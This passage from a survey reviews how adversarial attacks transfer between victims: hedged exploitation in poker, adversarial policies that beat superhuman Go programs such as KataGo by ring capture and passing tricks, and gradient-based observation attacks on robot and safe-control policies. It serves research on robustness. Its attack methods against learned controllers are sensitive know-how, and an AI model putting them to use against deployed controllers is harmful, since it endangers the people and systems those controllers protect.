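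An attacker with several hedged responses can choose among them during play. Johanson and colleagues gave one player the hedged responses to PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298, and another the full best responses to the same four. Both players used UCB1, an algorithm that tries each option and increasingly favours whichever has performed best. They faced the four modelled programs and two unmodelled ones, BluffBot and Monash, which had come second and third in one event of the 2006 competition. Each pairing played 50 matches of 1,000 hands.

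Both players did better on average than CFR5 against the modelled programs. The player with full best responses did so only because of its results against A80, and it did worse than CFR5 against the other three. It also did badly against BluffBot and Monash, which had not been modelled, while the player with hedged responses won more against them than CFR5 did. This is the study's best evidence that a hedged attack can carry over to an unfamiliar victim, but it covers only two programs, and the player could switch responses as it learned which ones worked.

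### Choosing p

The definition itself limits how much risk a given p can bring. Equilibrium play scores at least v against every victim in the class, so the best guarantee over the class is at least v too. Call the attack's winnings from the model, above v, its gain. Then p × (v + gain) + (1 − p)(v − ε) ≥ v, which rearranges to

ε ≤ gain × p / (1 − p).

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, state this bound and note that it applies to the original restricted Nash response. With p = 0.5, the attacker never risks more than it stands to gain from the model. With p = 0.9 it may risk up to nine times as much, and with p = 0.99 up to ninety-nine times. The actual risk is often far lower. In Leduc poker with p = 0.5, the exploitability of their version of the method rarely reached a tenth of its gain.

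The first steps away from equilibrium add little risk for what they gain, while the last steps towards a full best response add a lot. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, plotted this trade-off for four small games. They suggest values between 0.5 and 0.8 for a noticeable gain at little risk, and values above 0.9 only if winning matters much more than safety. The right value also depends on the victim, since Johanson and colleagues needed different values to reach the same 100 millibets.

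Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, choose p from the data during play. Their attacker counts the victim's actions and models only the deviations from equilibrium that the counts establish statistically. It then computes a hedged response, calculates that response's exact exploitability, and plays it only if that exploitability is within a fixed budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the attacker's winnings, but it cannot push the average loss over the budget. In Leduc poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the attacker ended up winning 0.209 a hand on average from 24 opponents. An attacker that used the same model but tossed a coin between the best response and the equilibrium won 0.227, but its exploitability was 2.04 at one point. The drawback of Li and Huang's method is that it learns slowly. When an opponent's errors were small and spread over many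 decisions, 800 hands were usually too few to confirm them, so the attacker kept to equilibrium play. The method also requires a game small enough to compute exact best responses.

Ganzfried and Sun argue that an attacker that is fairly confident in its model should plan the remaining hands only against victims that play slightly differently from the model, rather than against the worst case, a perfect nemesis. This would allow more aggressive attacks, but it would offer no protection if the victim turned out to be a different program altogether.

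### What the hedge guarantees

The limit on losses holds against every opponent, whether or not it resembles the model, but only in the game where the attacker computed it. Johanson and colleagues' limit of 100 millibets applies to the small game. In full Texas hold'em, an opponent that distinguishes hands the small game treats as the same might win more, though none of the eight programs did.

The theorem shows that no equally safe strategy wins more from the model μ, but the real victim may differ from μ. The stronger guarantee, a score of at least v, applies if the victim follows the model with probability p or more. This condition can exclude victims that look fairly similar to the model. The scissors-heavy victim in the small example meets it only if p is at most one half, and at that level the hedge is uniform play and wins nothing.

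ε is a loss per hand, so an attacker that keeps relying on an outdated model can lose that much on every hand. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the attacker's total departure from a near-equilibrium policy over a session. The attacker returns to that policy when it reaches the limit or when the victim's recent actions stop matching its earlier ones. In Leduc poker, this method scored 0.072 more than the near-equilibrium policy against weak opponents and 0.013 less against the opponent it did worst against.

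### Models built from few hands

Two years after the original study, Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed that the restricted Nash response can fail when the model comes from limited records. Their victim was a slightly over-aggressive program that resembled an earlier one called Orange. They found three problems:

- Even with a million recorded games, raising p increased winnings against the model while eventually reducing them against the real program.
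- With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the attacker both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting the victim.
- Records of the victim playing itself were useless, because they left out many situations and the model fell back on always calling.

A single p expresses the same confidence in every part of the model, although the victim may have acted thousands of times in one situation and never in another. Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response gives each situation its own probability of following the model. One version uses

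Pmax × n / (s + n),

where n is the number of times the victim acted in that situation, s is a constant and Pmax plays the role of p. With s = 1 and Pmax = 1, the probability is 0 for an unseen situation, 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. Where there are no data, the attacker prepares for the worst, so the model no longer needs a default action. In the language of the previous section, this class is rectangular, because the victim can depart from the model at each decision independently. The proof above does not carry over directly, since it relies on one coin toss for the whole hand.

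This version stopped the overfitting even with Pmax = 1, as did two others that also required several observations before trusting the model fully. A version that trusted the model after a single observation still overfit, so the default action had been only part of the problem. With a rule that raised confidence steadily over the first ten observations, the attacker did at least as well as equilibrium play even with only 100 recorded games, although it gained very little from so few. The attacker could also use games the victim had played against itself.

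The formula has a Bayesian justification. A Bayesian attacker starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the policies the victim might have, and updates it from the records. A single prior provides no hedge. Ganzfried and Sun prove that an attack scores the same against a distribution over policies as against the average policy, so the attacker still ends up with a best response to one model. Johanson and Bowling take the worst case over a set of priors, each equivalent to at most s imaginary observations per situation. With Pmax = 1, the data-biased response is exactly the attack with the best guarantee over that set.

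### Larger games

Counterfactual regret minimization originally went through the whole game tree at every step. Ponsen and colleagues sampled individual hands instead, which computed restricted responses faster in small games. They also tested the method in limit hold'em with only about 20,000 recorded hands per victim and p = 0.75. Because the records were sparse, they trained a decision tree to predict the victim's actions from five features, including its position and the amount of betting so far. Against Poki, a rule-based program, the attacker won 369 millibets a hand, compared with 59 for a near-equilibrium player using the same simplified game. Against Sparbot, the commercial release of PsOpti4, the attacker lost 39 and the near-equilibrium player lost 91, a difference too small to rule out chance.

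When a game is too large to solve in advance even with sampling, programs search a few moves ahead during play and use a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. Milec and colleagues' 2021 paper combines this search with the restricted Nash response. After each move, the program solves a new piece of the game, and the standard ways of connecting that piece to the earlier ones assume that the strategy will not become more exploitable. An attacker that exploits a model of its opponent deliberately accepts becoming more exploitable, so these methods can overestimate or underestimate its exploitability. The paper's method instead keeps all the earlier pieces in the calculation. This makes each successive search larger, which is manageable in poker but not in long games such as Stratego.

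In Leduc poker, the method won more than twice as much as the most profitable equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. In full no-limit hold'em, the unhedged version (p = 1) beat Slumbot by 1.77 big blinds a hand. This result shows that the search can find large weaknesses in a big game, but it doesn't test the hedge.

The search also assumes that the victim plays perfectly beyond its depth limit, so it cannot plan for later mistakes. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, show this with a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board with one single-square ship. The victim always shoots at the top-left corner last, so the attacker should hide its ship there. The unhedged 2021 method scored 0.25, the value of the game, when it looked one or two of the victim's moves ahead, and it found the winning placement only when it looked three moves ahead.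 The 2025 method replaces the assumption of perfect play with simulated games in which the model keeps playing to the end, and it won every time at any depth.

To stay hedged, the 2025 method must also account for a victim that may play as damagingly as it can after the search stops. It therefore lets both players choose from a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game. In Leduc poker, with only two strategies on the list, the attacker came closer to the ideal trade-off than the 2021 method did, but it could not reproduce unexploitable play, even when it gave the model no weight.

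## Transfer between Go programs

Researchers could hedge in poker because they could solve a simplified version of the game. Go is too large for that. Wang and colleagues trained their attackers only to beat David Wu's KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, with no penalty for losing to other opponents. The cyclic attacker beats KataGo almost every time but wins only about one game in twenty against two other strong programs, although they share the weakness it exploits.

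### The passing trick

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Once both players have passed, each side scores the points its stones occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus, here 6.5 points, for moving second.

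Human players rarely capture stones that are certain to die; they stop early and agree which ones to remove. The computer rules that Wang and colleagues used score the board as it stands, except for removing stones caught inside unconditionally safe groups. An empty area that borders both colours counts for neither player.

The passing attacker relies on this difference. It surrounds one corner and leaves stray stones across the rest of the board. KataGo treats the game as won and passes. The attacker passes too, and KataGo scores nothing for the large areas that contain the stray stones. Without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated a chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points, but KataGo lost by 86 after the attacker's next move.

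KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to use. Wang and colleagues had turned off its options for human-style play, so the loss was not just a disagreement over scoring customs.

### Capturing a ring

The cyclic attacker trained against the altered KataGo, which is immune to the passing trick. A Go expert on the team described one of its wins. Before the tenth move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it with a closed ring of stones. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded this ring. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189, when the attacker closed the last way out.

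Even a player with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that KataGo's network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the information would return to where it started. The network would not detect the repetition, so it would count the same liberties again and rate the group as very safe.

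A novice on the team beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing attacker by more than 250, according to *Human games*, the team's published page of game records. An opponent this weak should almost never beat a strong program by ordinary play, so even a win rate of a few per cent is evidence of a weakness in the program.

### More search

The table shows how the cyclic attacker did, without further training, against victims increasingly unlike the one it trained on. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are other open-source programs. Tseng and colleagues built the last victim around a different kind of neural network, and they give the result against it only as a percentage. The attacker always used 600 visits. The intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the game counts.

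| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered KataGo (the training victim) | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) | 94–97% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) | 96–98% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) | 69–91% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) | 58–84% |
| Later, larger KataGo network | 200 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 93–100% |
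| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 8 of 132 (6.1%) | 2.7–11.6% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 5 of 142 (3.5%) | 1.2–8.0% |
| Vision transformer | 512 | 2.5% | – |

KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker had trained against up to 131,072 visits, so only the results at one million and ten million show whether the attack carries over to deeper search than it was trained against. Ten million visits is about 76 times the training maximum and takes more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. Even at the low end of the interval for ten million visits, 58%, the attacker wins more often than it loses.

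The drop from 95.7% to 72% doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the first figure comes from the altered program and the second from the original. KataGo also split its search across 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million, while the other tests normally used one. For the same number of visits, more threads tend to make a program weaker, so a single-threaded KataGo might have done better. The tests at one and ten million visits had only 50 games each, so the underlying win rate could easily be the same for both.

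The attack still works against deeper search partly because its traps are set many moves before the capture. The expert examined 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo with ten million visits and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 8.4 moves, and the count was never below five. In 25 wins by an earlier version of the attacker against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the average was 6.4 moves, and the count was only three in six of the games. Selection may explain some of the difference, since a victim that searches deeply escapes shallow traps and the sample includes only the attacker's wins. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small because the attacker still wins most of its games.

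Partway through its training, the attacker used an attack that did not scale this way. It surrounded large groups that were nearly out of liberties, most of which were not rings. This consistently beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, but almost never when it used 4,096 visits. KataGo could usually still save itself until the move before the capture, so a little search was enough to detect the threat.

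Tseng and colleagues found the same split among attackers they trained against hardened versions of KataGo playing with at most about a thousand visits. Three of their ring attacks won 59%, 65% and 75% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and still won 42%, 27% and 56% at 65,536. Two other ring attacks won 81% and 91% at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

A sixth attack, the "gift attack", did not use rings. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from capturing back. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply beyond about 1,000. It works only if the victim searches enough to favor the gift but not enough to find the consequence, which is always the same few moves away. A ring attack can push the danger more moves ahead, but this difference does not explain why two of the ring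 attacks also collapsed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the length of training or the starting network was responsible, but neither explanation fits all their attackers.

### Other versions of KataGo

By the end of its training, the passing attacker beat the newest KataGo network almost every time, but it won about 22% of games against the first network in its curriculum, which came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each test against the older network used 50 games, so the confidence interval for that win rate runs from about 12% to 36%. Neither network used search, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the result is not strictly zero-shot transfer because the attacker had trained against both.

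The older network was still vulnerable. Without search, it lost every game to a scripted opponent that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win, and every game to one that played randomly near the edge. These attacks stopped working once Wang and colleagues gave the network the rule against early passing, so both had evidently relied on the same trick as the trained attacker. The trained attacker could no longer reliably exploit this weakness, even though random play could.

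Wang and colleagues conclude from such results that each version of KataGo has its own vulnerabilities. But the scripted opponents suggest that, at least for the passing trick, both networks had the weakness and the attacker had learned to reach it in a way suited to only one of them.

The cyclic attacker's results suggest the same conclusion. Its attack on the newest network worked well on the older one just described, but not on a much smaller network from early in KataGo's training. The expert looked at games from the period when the attacker was becoming less able to beat this small network. At the time, the attacker gave up most of the board to build one large target. The small network tended to play defensive moves when far ahead, whether or not it needed them, and some of these happened to save the target. The expert saw no sign that the network played them in response to the threat.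 This interpretation, based on a handful of games, suggests that the small network survived because of its defensive habits rather than better judgment of the position.

The attacker won all 50 games against a KataGo network that it had not trained against. This network had 60 blocks of layers, while the training victim had 40. KataGo's networks of different sizes train on a shared pool of games, so the larger one had probably learned similar ways of playing along with the weakness.

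After adversarial training, an attack trained on one network can work much less well against another network for the same program. After KataGo's developers began training it against ring positions, Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker on the hardened 60-block network. At 4,096 visits, the attacker won 188 of 400 games (47%) against that network, but only 51 of 400 (12.75%) against a hardened network with a different design. Its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

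Tseng and colleagues compared two hardened networks, one from KataGo's training and one they had hardened themselves. At 4,096 visits, an attacker trained on their own network won 59% of games against that network and 36% against KataGo's. An attacker trained on KataGo's network won only 5% against theirs. Transfer between two victims can therefore depend heavily on which one the attacker trained on.

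The gift attack did not carry over. It never beat the original KataGo, even when KataGo used only 4 visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the positions that the attack produces. They had the weakness, but the attacker could not steer them into those positions.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo learned from different games than KataGo. With the search settings in the table, each wins more than half its games against KataGo at 128 visits, so both probably play at a superhuman level. The cyclic attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The intervals overlap too much to tell which program is more vulnerable.

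When the attack does work, the victim can lose every point on the board. *Transfer*, another of the team's pages, lists two wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. A board has 361 points and White's bonus is 6.5, so the attacker held the whole board at the end of both games. Wang and colleagues had turned off resignation, and they chose these games to show what a win looks like.

Deeper search does not explain the low win rates, because KataGo with a million visits searched far more than either program and still lost 82% of its games. But the results do not show how much of the drop in win rate comes from using a strategy fitted to KataGo and how much from predicting the wrong program's replies.

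### The vision transformer

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. To test whether this design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. They trained the new network from scratch on games against itself. By their estimate, the network reached the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits, and with 65,536 it won two of three games against professionals.

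With 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the transformer, raising the transformer's search to as many as 2,048 visits. The retrained attacker won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits.

The two percentages were measured at very different search settings. More search usually helps the victim, so the original attacker would probably have won even less than 2.5% at 65,536 visits, and the benefit of retraining is if anything larger than the gap between the percentages. Retraining took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original attacker and 563 for the transformer itself. That is much less compute than starting again would take, but still a lot relative to training the victim.

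The retrained attacker still won by capturing rings, but its rings were nearer the centre of the board and the positions were more crowded. It also did very well against a small convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues had trained as a control, so the changes in its play did not depend on anything specific to transformers.

### A human attacker

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on both teams, studied the attacker's games and then played the ring attack without a computer's help. In this attack, the player sets up a small group for the program to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, makes the capture certain before the program responds, and keeps enough of the rest of the board to win.

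Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on a public Go server. The 95% interval for the win rate is 68% to 99.8%. In the remaining game the capture succeeded, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A top human player given that handicap would be almost certain to win.

JBXKata005 had no connection with the researchers, but it is a version of KataGo, so these wins are weak evidence of transfer to other programs. Leela Zero provides a better comparison. Pelrine won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits, with a confidence interval of 30% to 93% for the win rate, while the machine attacker won 8 of 132. Leela Zero searched up to about ten times as deeply against the machine, so the comparison is unfair to the machine. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits,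 but in only one published game. Other people have used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Tseng and colleagues report that the transformer was the easiest of their victims for Pelrine to beat with this kind of attack, even at 65,536 visits. The hardened versions of KataGo were less predictable. One attack, learned from games against a May 2024 network, beat a December 2023 network with 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Another took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. Pelrine got the gift attack to work only against a victim with one visit, and it failed at 256 and 512 visits.

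Unlike the machine attacker, Pelrine, a human, understands Go, can change plan when a program does something unexpected, and can learn from one game to the next. His wins show that the other programs have the weakness and that an attacker can exploit it without training against them. The wins alone do not show why the machine attacker so rarely succeeds at this.

### Why the machine's attack carries over poorly

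A forum comment attributed to Wu offers an explanation. Current Go programs make the same huge misjudgement once a ring exists, but they differ in how they choose among moves that look almost equally good. The attacker is losing for most of the game while it builds the trap, and at any point the victim can accidentally spoil the plan by preferring a different move.

An attacker can deal with these accidents by choosing a plan that few moves would disrupt, whoever the opponent is, or a plan that many moves would disrupt, as long as its training victim never plays them. Training rewards only wins against the training victim, so it favours the second plan whenever that plan wins even slightly more often. According to the comment, the attacker also often plays moves that throw away a won position. It has come to rely on its training victim not taking advantage, so it never learns that these moves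 are mistakes. Human players who use the attack tend to close off the opponent's chances as soon as they can.

Like the siege in the earlier example, the attack can fail because it depends on many of the victim's decisions. In the game described earlier, KataGo made about 57 moves between the start of the encirclement and the point of no return. If a victim had a 0.1% chance of accidentally disrupting the plan at each of those moves, the plan would survive 94% of the time, compared with 5% of the time against a program with a 5% chance per move. The second program would not need to understand rings any better than the first. These rates are invented, but they show that small differences in habit can produce a gap as large as the one between KataGo and Leela Zero.

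Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Wu entered ring positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. Pelrine's wins confirm that such errors decide real games. The small KataGo network whose needless defensive moves saved it disrupted the attack by accident, and the gift attack did not transfer at all despite a shared misjudgement. If the explanation is right, an attacker should also need relatively little retraining to beat a new victim, since it has to adjust its approach but not find a new weakness. That is roughly what happened with the transformer.

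Bad predictions in the attacker's search are the main competing explanation, and they certainly lost it some games. The expert examined ten games that the attacker lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the attacker had built a ring or something very close to one. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it, in some cases because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that would have made sense anyway for a player protecting a large lead.

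But prediction errors probably do not explain most of the gap. Tseng and colleagues say the attacker's search uses the victim's own network to predict replies. If they did this in the transformer test too, the attacker had a reasonable model of its opponent and still won only 2.5% of games. The passing attacker dropped to 22% against a victim that did not search, so ignoring the victim's search could not have caused that drop.

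The most direct test would be to examine the 261 games that the cyclic attacker lost to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. If the explanation is right, many of them should contain a ring, or the beginnings of one, that the program broke up without detecting the danger. Wang and colleagues published this kind of analysis only for games against KataGo.

### Why so many programs misjudge rings

Memorised habits can explain why the attack carries over poorly, but not why separately trained programs share the weakness. In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu was more than 70% confident that the shared weakness came from a combination of convolutional networks and too few examples. A simple method of counting liberties from stone to stone gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions. Rings are so rare in normal play that the network would gain little in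 training from a more complicated method.

The transformer's vulnerability is strong evidence that convolution is not a necessary cause. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board, small enough that the transformer should have been able to process all of it. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7%. Convolution may still make the problem somewhat worse, since the small convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would evaluate these positions correctly.

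The shortage of examples remains a plausible cause, and self-play could produce that shortage. A program that trains only against itself encounters few rings if neither side tends to make them, and it never plays an opponent that makes them on purpose. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause now that they have ruled out convolution. In their experiments, both the transformer and the convolutional control became vulnerable early in training and remained vulnerable as they got stronger. But both programs learned by self-play, so the experiments cannot distinguish a fault in self-play from a more general fault in deep learning. Distinguishing the two would require a strong Go program that had learned in some other way, for example against a varied population of opponents.

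## Transfer between robot and control policies

The Go attackers could influence KataGo only through the stones they played. An attacker facing a robot or a traffic signal may also be able to alter what the victim's sensors report. The two methods need different things from a surrogate. An attacker that acts as another agent has to bring about a series of real situations, and its plan can fail whenever the victim reacts differently from the surrogate. An attacker that alters observations can usually compute a new alteration at every step from what the victim is about to observe, so a mistake at one step need not cause one at the next. Good transfer by one method is therefore little evidence about how well the other will transfer.

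### Attackers that share the victim's world

The early evidence on attackers that act in the world comes from Gleave and colleagues. Their victims came from a published collection of simulated robots, which has three victims for humanoid sumo but only one runner. The sumo victims differ only in the random seed used in training. The transfer matrix covers 1,000 games per pairing and includes two controls, an opponent that moves at random and one that lies limp. Both controls won less than 1% of games at sumo and against the runner, but 30% to 50% in penalty kicks. If an attack won 40% of penalty shootouts against an unfamiliar victim, that would therefore be little evidence that the attack transfers.

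In sumo, an attacker loses as soon as it falls, so it could not collapse as it did against the runner and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The attack won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. All three victims had the same body, task and training method, so these do not determine how vulnerable a policy is. An attack transferred from the first victim to the third could win less often simply because the third is harder to beat.

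The blinded runner described earlier is an extreme case of failed transfer, since it won 99% of games against an attacker that beat the normal runner in 86%. Against ordinary blockers, blinding the runner hurt it, raising the blockers' win rate from 47% to 78%. For this attack, a surrogate has to respond to its opponent's body the way the victim does, so one that ran equally well but ignored its opponent would be useless.

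Transfer can also work in only one direction. The original attacker mostly failed against the retrained runners, but the new attackers that learned to trip those runners also beat the original runner. Tripping probably depends less than the original attack did on how a particular policy responds to what it observes.

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed physical contact. Their robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moved on the other side of a road that neither could cross, so the human could affect the robot only by being seen. Lim and Soh trained five robots from different random seeds, each alongside a human that moved at random. They then trained three attackers against each robot.

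The maximum score was 6, and every robot came close to it when the human moved at random. When an attacker controlled the human, mean scores fell by up to 126%. They could drop below zero because each step carried a small penalty. Typically the human loitered near a corner and the robot froze. One attacker trained on the fourth robot cut the third robot's mean score by 6.05 points, and it harmed the second robot more than the attackers trained on the second robot did.

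This result is plausible because an attacker trained on a victim only approximates the best response, and three training runs per robot can easily miss a better attack that a run against another robot finds. All five robots also had little practice with a human near the edge of the map, because a human that picks a random direction at every step rarely gets far. When Lim and Soh trained robots with a human that kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, the effect disappeared, and even the worst pairing averaged 5.27 points.

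The most likely reason these attacks carried over is therefore a common weakness in the training data. However, the evidence is thin, as it comes from 30 runs per pairing on one map with one learning algorithm, PPO. It also doesn't show what happens when the victim was trained with a different algorithm. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which attacks through bystanders that neither compete nor cooperate with the victim, leaves that test to future work.

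### Why observation attacks can tolerate a rough surrogate

Most observation attacks use gradients, which give the direction to change each input to make the victim's preferred action less likely. The simplest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes every input by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the attacker cannot compute the victim's gradients, it uses a surrogate's.

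A simplified victim shows how little the surrogate has to get right. Suppose the victim's preference for its usual action is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weight wᵢ on input i, and the surrogate's weights are vᵢ. An attacker that knows the victim can reduce the preference by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. An attacker that uses the surrogate reduces it by

ε × Σ wᵢ × sign(vᵢ).

The transferred attack depends only on the signs of the surrogate's weights. If the victim's weights all have the same magnitude and the surrogate has the right sign for a fraction q of them, the attack has 2q − 1 times the effect it would have if every sign were right. That is half the effect at q = 0.75 and none at q = 0.5.

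When a policy has many inputs, even slight agreement between the surrogate and the victim adds up across them. A typical Atari-playing policy receives four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. A random pattern of changes would typically move the policy's preference by about √28,224 = 168 times the effect of a single input. A surrogate with only 51% of the signs right would move it by about 564 times that effect, more than three times as far. These numbers are only illustrative, because real networks are not linear and neighbouring pixels are not independent. But they show why a surrogate too inaccurate for planning a long game can still be useful for altering observations, and why a transfer experiment needs a comparison with random noise.

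### Same policy, same algorithm, different algorithm

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested such attacks on policies for four Atari games, trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms. When the attacker had full access to the policy, changing each pixel by a thousandth of its range often halved the score. The attack was weaker when they computed the changes on another policy trained with the same algorithm, and weaker still when the other policy was trained with a different algorithm. Even then, it substantially lowered scores in most games.

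One variant, which changed a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel slightly, lost almost none of its effect when transferred between algorithms. In an example from Pong, the best such change added a false ball below the real one. Any policy that plays Pong well has to track the ball, so the attack probably exploits the task more than the details of one network. The samples were small, with ten games per result and at most three policies for each combination of game and algorithm. Some combinations had only one good policy, so there was no second policy of the same kind to use as a surrogate.

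Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, made the comparison in far more detail for robot arms that learn by imitating human demonstrations. They computed one fixed pattern for each source policy and added it to every camera image. The table gives the share of attempts in which the arm still completed the hardest of three tasks, fitting a square nut onto a rod. The columns are the victims: plain imitation, a version with memory (LSTM-GMM), a policy that refines random noise into an action (Diffusion Policy) and a transformer (VQ-BeT). A fifth method, implicit imitation, appears only as a source because it almost never completed this task even without an attack.

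| Source of the pattern | Plain imitation | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Plain imitation | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Implicit imitation | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| VQ-BeT | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

Where source and victim have the same name, they are separately trained policies of the same type. These pairings are the most damaging or close to it in every column of the matrix, so on this task the training method does predict transfer. But patterns computed on Diffusion Policy also ruined every other victim's performance, while patterns from the other methods barely affected Diffusion Policy.

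The order also changes with the task. On a task where the arm moved a drink can between bins, Diffusion Policy's success rate was 0.99 under random noise but 0.31 under a pattern from a plain imitation policy. LSTM-GMM's success rate on the same task was lower under a pattern from Diffusion Policy (0.11) than under one from another LSTM-GMM policy (0.48). Similarly, one of Lim and Soh's robots did worse against another robot's attacker than against its own.

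Kalra and colleagues report that transferred attacks cut success by up to 88% on the easiest task, lifting a cube, but random noise alone produced more than half of that drop. The figure comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success fell from 0.95 to 0.11 under the transferred attack and to 0.41 under random noise. Among the other victims that could lift the cube reliably, none fell below 0.93 under a pattern from a different method, although a pattern from another plain-imitation policy cut plain imitation to 0.77. Results also vary considerably by chance. Plain imitation succeeded at the nut task in 50% of attempts with no attack and 64% with random noise, and the noise is very unlikely to have helped.

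All five methods used the same type of image-processing network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of shared visual features. Kalra and colleagues leave this question open.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a similar asymmetry with a different attack in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*. They slightly changed the simulated robot's position or speed, rather than its observations or another agent's behaviour, and let its controller continue from there. For a one-legged hopping robot, 98% of the changed states that made the robot fall under a controller trained with the PPO algorithm also made it fall under one trained with another algorithm, A2C. Only 13% of the states that made it fall under the A2C controller also did so under the PPO controller. Transfer was generally lower for a robot called HalfCheetah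 than for the hopper or a four-legged robot.

Some nudged states may be impossible for any controller to recover from, which would inflate the measured transfer. Xiong and colleagues also don't report how often the A2C controller falls when it starts from the PPO controller's ordinary states. If it often does, the 98% reflects unfamiliar starting positions more than the nudges.

### A shared task instead of a shared policy

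Knowing the task may be enough without any access to the victim. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers trained to drive or fly within safety limits. Their attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and access to a simulation of the same task. From these it builds three models:

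- a score that distinguishes the states in the recordings from the states a learner reaches by itself, as a stand-in for danger;
- a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action;
- a surrogate policy, which is the learner itself.

At each step, the attacker looks for a small change to the observation that would make the surrogate choose an action leading to a high danger score. It then passes the changed observation to the real controller. In simulation, these changes caused more safety violations than random ones in 12 of 15 combinations of task and change size.

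The recordings used to build an attack need not come from the victim. Fan and colleagues tested 11 pairs of independently trained controllers, building the attack from one controller's recordings and using it on the other, with three sizes of change for each pair. Across these 33 comparisons, the median ratio of the damage done with the other controller's recordings to that done with the victim's own was 1.03, so in a typical comparison it made almost no difference whose recordings the attacker had.

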